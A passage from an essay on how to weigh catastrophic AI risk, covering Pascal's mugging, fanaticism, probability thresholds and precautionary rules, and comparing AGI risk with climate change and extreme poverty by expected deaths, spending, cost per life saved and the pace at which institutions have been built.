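Expected harm can also give absurd results when the stakes are vast. Eliezer Yudkowsky named one such case "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom developed it in 2009. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save 10²⁰ lives in return. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵. The expected number of lives saved is then 100,000, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you lower the probability, he can promise to save more people.

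The general view behind this result is fanaticism, the claim that for any guaranteed benefit, a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better. Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or take a one in a billion chance of preventing an extinction that would rule out 10¹⁶ future lives. The second option saves ten million lives in expectation, so a fanatic would choose it and let the million people die, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail.

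Most people reject that choice, but it is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose someone offers to multiply the number of lives you save by ten if you let the probability of saving them fall by 0.1% of its current value. That looks like an excellent trade. But after about 20,700 such trades, a certainty has become a one-in-a-billion chance. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

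Some writers avoid fanaticism by ignoring probabilities below a threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million for everyday life, and the philosopher Bradley Monton about 1 in 2 quadrillion. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a person who ignores each of many small risks can ignore a large total risk.

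Even so, the thresholds help to show when the objection applies. The sceptics' median of 0.12%, or about 1 in 830, is well above all three, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. LeCun's figure is below Buffon's threshold, but he gave only an upper limit, so we can't tell whether it is below Borel's. Price also answers the mugging objection by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

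That reply only partly succeeds, because a decision-maker should care about the chance that her own action prevents the disaster. If the risk is 10% but a small grant has only a one in a billion chance of preventing it, the case for the grant could still be fanatical. A national programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 65,000 is less open to this objection, although that reduction is still below Buffon's threshold. The case for the programme also doesn't depend on vast stakes, because Shulman and Thornley calculate that it is worth its cost even when they count only people alive today.

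### If every century is dangerous

Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives has a further consequence. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and humanity always begins the current one. The expected number of centuries, counting this one, is

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

If the risk r is 10% per century, humanity can expect to survive for 1/r centuries, or ten. Suppose a programme removes all of this century's risk but doesn't change the risk in later centuries. Humanity is then certain to reach the next century and can expect another 1/r centuries from there. The total is 1 + 1/r centuries, or eleven.

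Removing all of this century's risk would add one century to humanity's expected future. If the risk were 20% per century, for example, the expected total would rise from five centuries to six. In general, removing a share f of this century's risk gains f of a century, whatever the level of risk, so a programme that removes a hundredth of the risk is worth about one year of human history. A higher risk doesn't make prevention more valuable in this model, because it also makes humanity less likely to survive long enough to enjoy the benefit.

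The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 10% this century and one in a million in every later century, humanity can expect a million more centuries once it gets through this one. Removing the present risk would therefore add 100,000 expected centuries. Ord believes that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, which would support a figure like this. Thorstad replies that people who claim this need to explain why the risk would fall so far and stay low for so long.

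One common explanation for why the danger might be temporary is that a safe superintelligence would protect humanity from everything else, but this is another uncertain claim about a machine nobody has built. Even a 1% chance that the danger is temporary would raise the expected gain from one century to about a thousand centuries, so almost all of the value would depend on that 1%. Although 1% isn't tiny, the argument has some of the same problems as the mugging case, because a guess about the very distant future outweighs everything people know about the present.

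Thorstad's arithmetic is a good reason to distrust claims that a slight reduction in risk is worth billions of lives. It weakens the case for protecting people alive now much less, because a catastrophe would kill them whether or not their descendants would otherwise have survived for a million centuries.

### Rules that need less precision

Price's rule is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow a similar rule when they accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price therefore thinks the burden of proof should fall mainly on people who want to dismiss the risk from AI. He takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk.

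He acknowledges that the comparison is crude. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so they can measure their accident rate, but nobody could run enough trials to show that AGI had a failure rate as low as 1 in 10 million. Requiring AGI to meet this limit before launch would therefore amount to a ban. The limit makes more sense as a threshold for investigating a risk. Emergency rooms can tolerate false alarms because a heart test is cheap, and a rule for AI should likewise take account of the cost of each response.

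In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman studied a related problem involving extreme climate outcomes. Some probability distributions have "fat tails", meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. Suppose each outcome is ten times as bad as the last. If each is a hundredth as likely as the last, it adds a tenth as much to the expected harm, and analysts can safely ignore the worst cases. If each is a fifth as likely, it adds twice as much, and the worst cases dominate the total.

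Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions the expected loss from climate change has no upper limit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't produce a sensible budget. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this depends on special assumptions about how much people would give up to avoid a complete collapse. Weitzman wanted economists to pay more attention to the worst cases and to treat climate policy partly as insurance, but he didn't recommend unlimited spending.

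If only living people count, the loss from AI has a limit, so the infinite result doesn't apply, but the lesson about insurance still does. Officials who use only their best guess of the risk leave out the possibility that the guess is far too low, which may account for most of the expected harm.

Precautionary rules don't need an exact probability. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this rule would support testing and contingency plans, but judging whether a measure is cost-effective still requires some estimate of how likely the damage is.

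The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a stricter rule called maximin, under which people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He limits it to cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable but realistic, and people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. AI arguably meets the first two conditions. The third is much less clear, since someone with a fatal illness may care a great deal about cures that AGI could bring. Precaution can also be a reason to pause or to continue, because a reckless rival might build AGI first if a careful country pauses.

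The table shows what to do under each rule at three levels of risk. The first row gives what removing a thousandth of the risk of death would be worth to 340 million Americans, at $10 million a life and without discounting.

| Rule | 10% | 1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Spend up to $340 billion | Spend up to $34 billion | Spend up to $3.4 million |
| Borel's threshold | Count the risk | Count the risk | Borderline |
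| Price's limit of 1 in 10 million | Take it very seriously | Take it very seriously | Still take it seriously |
| Weitzman's insurance | Buy substantial protection | Buy substantial protection | Find out whether the estimate could be far too low |
| Rio Declaration | Take cost-effective measures | Take cost-effective measures | Take cheap measures, if the threat is credible |
| Gardiner's maximin | Avoid the worst outcome, if his conditions hold | The same | Probably doesn't apply, because the outcome is hardly realistic |

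All of the rules support some action at both 10% and 1%, but they differ greatly on how much. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that many frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally trigger compulsory safeguards.

The case for a large programme mostly disappears if the risk is one in a million, but very few people have good grounds for a figure that low. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that the risk is one in a million, but accepts a 0.1% chance that the people who say 10% are right. Her overall estimate should be about 1 in 10,000, which is about a hundred times her starting figure.

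## Comparing AGI risk with climate change and extreme poverty

People who want AGI ranked alongside climate change and extreme poverty may mean any of these:

- **Equal expected harm.** AGI can be expected to kill or hurt about as many people as either of the others.
- **An equal claim on the next dollar.** An extra dollar spent on AGI would prevent about as much harm as an extra dollar spent on either of the others.
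- **Equal institutional standing.** AGI should have permanent agencies, regular summits and a large budget, as they do.

A problem can qualify in one of these ways but not another. A huge volcanic eruption would do enormous harm, but nobody knows how to stop one, so most extra money for preventing eruptions would be wasted. A cheap vaccine for a rare disease can be an excellent use of the next million dollars, even if the disease doesn't need its own ministry. NASA has a permanent office for defending the planet against asteroids, although a major impact this century is very unlikely.

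### Counting the harm

Extreme poverty is the easiest of the three to count. The World Bank defines it as living on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for each country's cost of living. In September, the World Bank (2026) estimated that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world, were below that line in 2024, and projected 9.8% for 2026. Its *Poverty* page gives 811 million for 2026, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990. According to *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026), progress is now at its slowest in decades, and over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance.

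Even these numbers are uncertain. Between March and September the Bank lowered its count for 2024 by 22.5 million people, mainly because a new survey replaced an extrapolation for South Asia. A broader UN index, which includes measures such as housing, sanitation and schooling, counts 1.2 billion people in acute poverty. The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports an increase of 51.5 million in a year, but population growth explains much of it, and only 13 of the 108 countries had new data. Still, nobody seriously doubts that hundreds of millions of people are extremely poor.

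Deaths from extreme poverty are harder to count, because death certificates don't list poverty as a cause. The UN estimated that 4.8 million children under five died in 2023. Most lived in poorer countries, and many died of diseases that cheap treatments can prevent.

The World Health Organization estimated in 2014 that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malaria, diarrhoea, heat and childhood undernutrition. Other causes would add to this. In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that climate change would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by about 4.1°C, but only about 9 million if governments held warming to 2.4°C. 80,000 Hours expects 2–3°C of warming in its guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, so the number of deaths is probably nearer the lower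 figure.

Expected deaths from AGI depend almost entirely on the probability. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, the forecasts described earlier imply these expected deaths by 2100:

- 9.8 million at 0.12%, the median of the sceptics in the 2023 exercise
- 31 million at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament
- 246 million at 3%, the AI experts' median in the same tournament
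- 1.6 billion at 20%, the median of the worried group in the 2023 exercise.

So even the sceptics' figure is about as large as Bressler's lower estimate for climate change. The risk from AI would have to be about 1% to match his higher estimate.

The risk from AI would have to be higher to match child deaths. If 4.8 million children a year kept dying until 2100, the total would be about 355 million, and the risk from AI would need to be about 4.3% to match it. Child deaths will probably keep falling, which would lower that threshold, but the total leaves out the harm poverty does to adults and to everyone who survives a childhood of hunger. The AGI figures are too high if some of the catastrophes that forecasters had in mind would leave billions of people alive.

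On these numbers, one can reasonably argue that AGI's expected harm equals that of climate change, at least in deaths. Arguing that it also equals the harm from extreme poverty requires assuming a probability of catastrophe that many experts would accept but most superforecasters would reject.

### Why extinction is a poor measure of climate harm

Some writers compare AGI with climate change by asking how likely each is to end humanity. By that measure, AGI is by far the greater risk. Ord put the existential risk from climate change over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020), compared with 1 in 10 for AI. He has since lowered his figure for climate change because extreme warming now looks less likely, given progress in controlling emissions and a better understanding of how strongly the climate responds to carbon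 dioxide (Ord, *The Precipice revisited*, 2024).

Some people think 1 in 1,000 was already much too high. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, argues that a typical expert would give a far lower figure. It criticises a 2023 paper that estimated about 6 billion deaths from starvation if the world warmed by 8–12°C, partly for assuming that people wouldn't change how much land they farmed.

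The philosopher Peter Singer explains in *Will we survive the next 100 years?* (Oman Observer, 2024) why even runaway warming might not be an existential risk. If most of the planet became too hot to live on, people could still live in Antarctica and the far north, and their descendants could spread out again once the Earth cooled. Billions of people could die in such a world, and Singer isn't saying that this would be tolerable, but it would still not count as an existential catastrophe.

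This is why extinction is a bad way to measure climate harm. Humanity would survive the 9 to 83 million deaths in Bressler's estimates, so a ranking by extinction risk gives them no weight. It also leaves out farmers who lose their land and people who have to leave their homes. A government with citizens on a flood plain can't accept that, though someone who cares overwhelmingly about future generations might.

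80,000 Hours makes a similar omission when it discusses economic damage. It takes a pessimistic estimate that climate change will cut world GDP by 30%, and points out that if growth continues at 2.5% a year, people in 75 years would still be 4.2 times richer than today, instead of six times. This is good evidence that civilisation would survive, but the figure is an average, and growth in countries like Canada can raise it without helping a family in the Sahel whose crops fail. The group itself accepts that the poorest people will suffer most.

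### What governments and donors spend

80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $1 billion a year on AI alignment and control, and that about 1,000 people research them. All countries together give under $200 billion a year in development aid. Climate finance is about $1.6 trillion, including $6–10 billion from philanthropists as of 2024.

These figures don't measure the same thing. Much of the $1.6 trillion is investment in projects such as solar farms, which the owners expect to profit from. A chart in the same guide gives climate spending as $100 billion. AI safety receives either a 1,600th or a hundredth as much as climate change, depending on the figure used. The aid figure also leaves out what poor countries spend on their own people, which makes poverty look more neglected than it is.

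AI safety has at least grown quickly. *What if the 1% gave 10%?*, a report from about 2023 by Moorhouse, Harris and colleagues, estimated that increasing funding for safe and beneficial AI tenfold would cost $1.5 billion. That implies the field was getting less than $200 million a year.

The same report estimates what it would cost to lift everyone out of extreme poverty for a year by giving them cash. If donors could give each person exactly the right amount, $100 billion would be enough. Because they can't, the report adds 15% for overheads, assumes that a third of recipients would be above the poverty line, makes the payments 50% larger than the minimum, and allows for inflation. The total is $258 billion, or roughly $430 for each of the 600 million people then below the old line of $2.15 a day. It would be higher now because the line has been raised and 811 million people are below it.

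This shows that two causes can have an equal claim on the next dollar but warrant very different budgets. Even if AGI and poverty were equally good uses of money today, poverty programs could use hundreds of billions of dollars in a year, whereas AI safety would run out of qualified people long before spending that much. Ord has suggested that the world spend 1% of its GDP on reducing the risk of extinction from all sources, up from less than 0.001% in his 2020 estimate. Singer thinks it would be hard to argue that this is too much, but it doesn't seem that hard, since 1% of world GDP is about $1 trillion a year and a thousandfold increase would waste a lot of money unless it took decades.

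### The cost of saving a life

According to 80,000 Hours, the charity evaluator GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000. Health services in rich countries often pay more than $1 million to save a life. AGI work is the better use of an additional dollar only if it does more good per dollar than the charities GiveWell found.

An extra $1 billion could save about 333,000 children. To prevent as many expected deaths, the same money spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 25,000. If the risk is 20%, that means removing only about a 5,000th of it. If the risk is 0.12%, it means removing about a thirtieth, which is a lot for $1 billion. If the risk is one in a million, the money would prevent more deaths if spent on saving children, because even removing the whole extinction risk would cost more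 than $120,000 per expected death prevented.

The $10 billion programme considered earlier cost from $1,220 to $122,000 per expected death averted, depending on whether it removed a tenth or a thousandth of a 1% risk. The best health charities' costs per death averted fall within that range, near the low end. Counting years of life instead of lives slightly favours the charities, because the young children they save usually have more years ahead than the average person.

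Cutting emissions looks like an expensive way to prevent deaths. Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death this century. If it costs $50 to avoid a tonne, preventing a death costs about $220,000. That figure leaves out cleaner air, better crops and other benefits, so deaths alone are not a fair measure of climate policy. But it shows that climate change can have a huge budget and high standing even if the next dollar spent on it would save more lives elsewhere.

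| | AGI | Climate change | Extreme poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How certain the harm is | Disputed; estimates of catastrophe by 2100 range from about 0.1% to 20% in the 2023 exercise alone | Certain; severity depends on emissions | Certain |
| Who suffers, and when | Possibly everyone, at an unknown date | Mostly poor people, now and for centuries | 811 million people in 2026 (World Bank) |
| Expected deaths | 9.8 million to 1.6 billion by 2100 | 9–83 million by 2100 (Bressler, 2021) | No direct count; 4.8 million children under five died of all causes in 2023 (UN) |
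| Can people undo it? | Not extinction or a permanent loss of control | Mostly not for centuries, though people can adapt | Often, but not deaths or the effects of early hunger |
| Current spending per year | About $1 billion on alignment and control (80,000 Hours, about 2025) | $1.6 trillion, or $100 billion on a narrower count (the same) | Under $200 billion in aid (the same) |
| Cost per death averted | $1,220 to $122,000 in the illustration; nobody has measured it | About $220,000 at $50 a tonne, ignoring other benefits | About $3,000 for the best charities (the same) |

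The figure for the best health charities is by far the most reliable in the bottom row, because researchers have tested their treatments in randomised trials. A cautious donor might reasonably choose those charities over work on AGI risk, even if the AGI estimate has a better average.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems

80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability, and multiplies the three. One way to see why multiplication makes sense is to write the method as

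good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms in the middle cancel out, and the three brackets are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. An extra $10 million is a 1% increase for a field that gets $1 billion, but only 0.005% for one that gets $200 billion. If the two problems were equally large and equally solvable, the money would do 200 times as much good in the field with less funding.

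The group uses this method to rank loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics highest, almost tied. It then lists great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change. It says that working on AI risks is plausibly 100 times more effective than working on global health, which it considers 100 times more effective than work on a typical US social problem.

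The group admits that any such ranking depends on "many value judgements and assumptions". The ones that matter most here are probably these:

- **Future people.** The group supposes that there could be a million future generations. If they count as much as people alive today, almost any problem that threatens human survival beats one that doesn't. Someone who counts only living people gets a much closer contest.
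- **Solvability.** Researchers can test a malaria drug on patients. The group accepts that it is much harder to know whether anyone is making progress on AI risk, so this part of the score is largely a guess, and the final answer can't be more reliable than that guess.
- **What counts as spending.** Using $100 billion instead of $1.6 trillion makes climate change look 16 times more neglected.

The method also assumes that the first dollars in a field do the most good. This assumption is usually sensible, but a field can be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it.

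Another reason for governments to be careful with this ranking is that the group wrote it for people choosing a career, who want to know where one more person would help most. Climate change comes last partly because so many people already work on it. That is a reason for a graduate to consider other problems, but not for a finance ministry to cut the climate budget. Cutting it would make climate change more neglected and move it up the list.

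### Known suffering and possible catastrophe

Many people feel that a child who has malaria today has a stronger claim to help than the possible victims of a machine that doesn't exist. Nobody needs a philosophical argument to know that malaria kills, whereas the argument that AI would seek power has a gap, as Thorstad shows in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

Part of this objection double-counts uncertainty. Deaths that may never happen already get less weight in a calculation of expected harm, so discounting them again for being speculative would need a separate reason.

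Another reason doesn't depend on doubt about the probabilities. Some philosophers think we should compare what each person stands to lose rather than add up small losses across many people. Without treatment, the child loses her life. Without another $1 billion for AI safety, each of 8.2 billion people might face a risk 0.004 percentage points higher, a difference nobody would notice. On this view, saving the child comes first, however many other people there are.

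I doubt many governments could live by that rule, since road safety and vaccination also protect millions of people from small risks.

A government that followed the rule strictly would also have to give up most climate policy, because one country's emissions cuts help each future victim very little. The rule gives some support to a milder position, that a government should keep its promises to people suffering now before it pays for protection against possible disasters.

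Distance in time is a weaker reason to prefer the child. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine leaving broken glass in a forest, where a child will cut her foot on it. Most people don't think the injury matters less if it happens in 100 years. But the glass is certain to cut someone, so the example doesn't show how to treat a harm that may never happen.

### Who would pay

Another objection is that poor people would be harmed so that rich people could address their own fears. If a donor country took $1 billion for AI safety out of its aid budget, about 333,000 children could die who would otherwise have lived, and their parents would have had no say in the decision. That would be a serious injustice even if the AI programme saved more lives in expectation.

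Money for reducing AGI risk doesn't have to come from climate or poverty budgets. 80,000 Hours notes that companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in more powerful AI. A 1% levy on $300 billion of that investment would raise $3 billion, three times what the world now spends on alignment and control, and the companies creating the risk would pay it. The fairness objection is therefore a weak argument against spending the money, though it is a good argument about which budget to use.

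The argument from poverty has more force against a long pause in AI development, because poor people could lose cures and growth that they need more than anyone. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, subtitled "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence", considers what the technology means for the 5.6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. But growth doesn't automatically reach the poorest. Global consumption has risen 70% since 1990 with little improvement for people in extreme poverty, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. Anyone who opposes a pause for the sake of the poor should also explain how the gains from AGI would reach them.

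### What AGI spending buys

The most damaging objection to giving AGI risk an equal claim on the next dollar is that nobody knows how much that dollar would reduce the risk. A malaria charity can count the children who survive, but an AI safety donor could fund the wrong research for twenty years without finding out. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that some of the harms these donors worry about may appear only in the future, which limits what they can learn about which strategies work.

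One reply is that early spending can show whether later spending is worthwhile. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a one in ten chance of working. If it works, it would avert 8.2 million expected deaths, and if not, it would do nothing. Funding it immediately would cost about $12,200 per expected death averted, four times as much as the best health charities. But if a $100 million study could first show whether the programme works, the government would have only a one in ten chance of needing to fund it. The expected cost, including the study, would be $1.1 billion. The expected number of deaths averted would still be 820,000, at about $1,340 each.

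The study makes a bad purchase worthwhile only if it gives the right answer, and the objectors doubt that it would. Researchers can't observe whether a programme prevents extinction, but they can observe whether a method finds bad goals that colleagues have hidden in a model, or whether it keeps agents inside a test network. Success wouldn't prove that the method would work on a much more capable system, though repeated failure would be a good reason to stop funding it. This reply supports research, testing and small trials far more than a $10 billion programme.

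Medical research gives some encouragement. 80,000 Hours says that research on oral rehydration therapy, a simple treatment for diarrhoea, helped reduce deaths from the disease by 3 million a year over five decades. However, the doctors who developed it could see within days whether a patient recovered, and AI safety researchers have no measure of success as clear as that.

### More than one catastrophe

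Most cost-benefit analysis evaluates one problem at a time. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can be badly misleading when a society faces several large threats. Even if preventing each catastrophe would be worth its cost on its own, preventing them all may be a mistake.

Their model describes catastrophes that permanently reduce what people can consume. Let w be the largest share of its consumption that a society would give up for ever to prevent a particular catastrophe, and τ the share it would actually have to give up. With one standard assumption about how much more an extra dollar matters to poorer people, the benefit of prevention is b = w / (1 − w). Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that makes this score as large as possible:

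(1 + the sum of the b's) × (the product of the (1 − τ)'s)

Suppose people would give up 50% of their consumption to prevent catastrophe A and 30% to prevent catastrophe B, so that b is 1 for A and about 0.43 for B. Preventing each one costs 20% of consumption.

| What society prevents | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Only B | 1.43 × 0.8 = 1.14 |
| Only A | 2 × 0.8 = 1.60 |
| Both | 2.43 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.55 |

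Preventing B is worthwhile on its own, since 1.14 is more than 1. But once society has paid to prevent A, also paying to prevent B makes society worse off. People have already given up a fifth of their consumption, so another sacrifice hurts more, and with A prevented they can expect a richer future in which B would be easier to bear.

The problem disappears when prevention is cheap. If each catastrophe cost only 1% to prevent, preventing both would score 2.38, well above the 1.98 for preventing A alone. AI safety spending is about a thousandth of 1% of world GDP, so it takes little money from climate policy or aid. A country that spent 15.8% of its GDP on AI safety, as in Jones's main case, would have to reconsider all its other spending.

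Human extinction doesn't fit easily into a model of lost consumption, and it can affect the value of other projects differently than lost consumption does. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before 2060, a sea wall that starts to protect people in 2060 is worth 10% less than it would be without that risk. The same goes for a school whose pupils will be adults by then.

The three problems also affect each other more directly. Climate change makes poverty worse by damaging harvests in hot countries. 80,000 Hours expects advanced AI to make clean energy and medicine much cheaper, which would help with both climate change and poverty, but in the meantime data centres use a great deal of electricity. Mass unemployment caused by AGI could push people back into poverty, especially in countries that can't tax the companies that profit. Governments fighting over water or refugees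 will find it harder to agree on limits for AI. Some measures could help with more than one of these problems, such as a reliable system for paying cash to people who lose their income to drought or automation.

### How long climate institutions took

Giving AGI risk equal institutional standing would mean building something like the institutions and treaties that governments have created for climate change. Governments held the first World Climate Conference in 1979 and set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. In 1992 they adopted a framework convention with no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, but it didn't come into force until 2005, and the US never ratified it. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, 27 years after they created the panel. Nearly every country joined it, though the US has since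 left twice.

Rich countries were also slow to deliver climate finance. In 2009 they promised to provide poorer countries with $100 billion a year by 2020, but they first reached that sum in 2022.

The UN created its scientific panel on AI in 2025. If AI governance moved as slowly as climate governance has, its equivalent of the Paris Agreement would arrive in 2052, after the median date for AGI even among forecasters who expect it to take longer. Advocates who want AGI to have the same standing as climate change should therefore hope that its governance follows a different model.

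Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed a framework convention in 1985 and binding limits in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which came into force in 1989. It helped that only a few companies made most of the chemicals and that those companies could develop substitutes. AGI also has few producers, which should make it easier to supervise than the millions of businesses that burn fossil fuels. But there is no obvious substitute for AGI that would earn its developers as much money. Governments may also fear that AGI would give a rival control of the world, which was never a concern with refrigerants.

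Governments can set up national bodies much faster than they can agree on a treaty. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 created an independent committee that advises on emissions targets and reports to Parliament on progress, and the committee published its first major report that same year. A government could set up a similar body for AGI. The law creating it could require ministers to publish plans for several possible AGI arrival dates and to answer the body's criticisms of those plans.

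Public support probably matters as much as legal design. According to Campos and Schiff, the climate movement had mass support and treated climate change as a social problem from early on, while a small elite has led the campaign against extreme AI risks and mostly treated them as a technical problem. An agency created by experts and donors may have few defenders when a new government wants to close it. Voters angry about AI in the 2026 elections could defend it if it also deals with their concerns about fraud, job losses and data centres.
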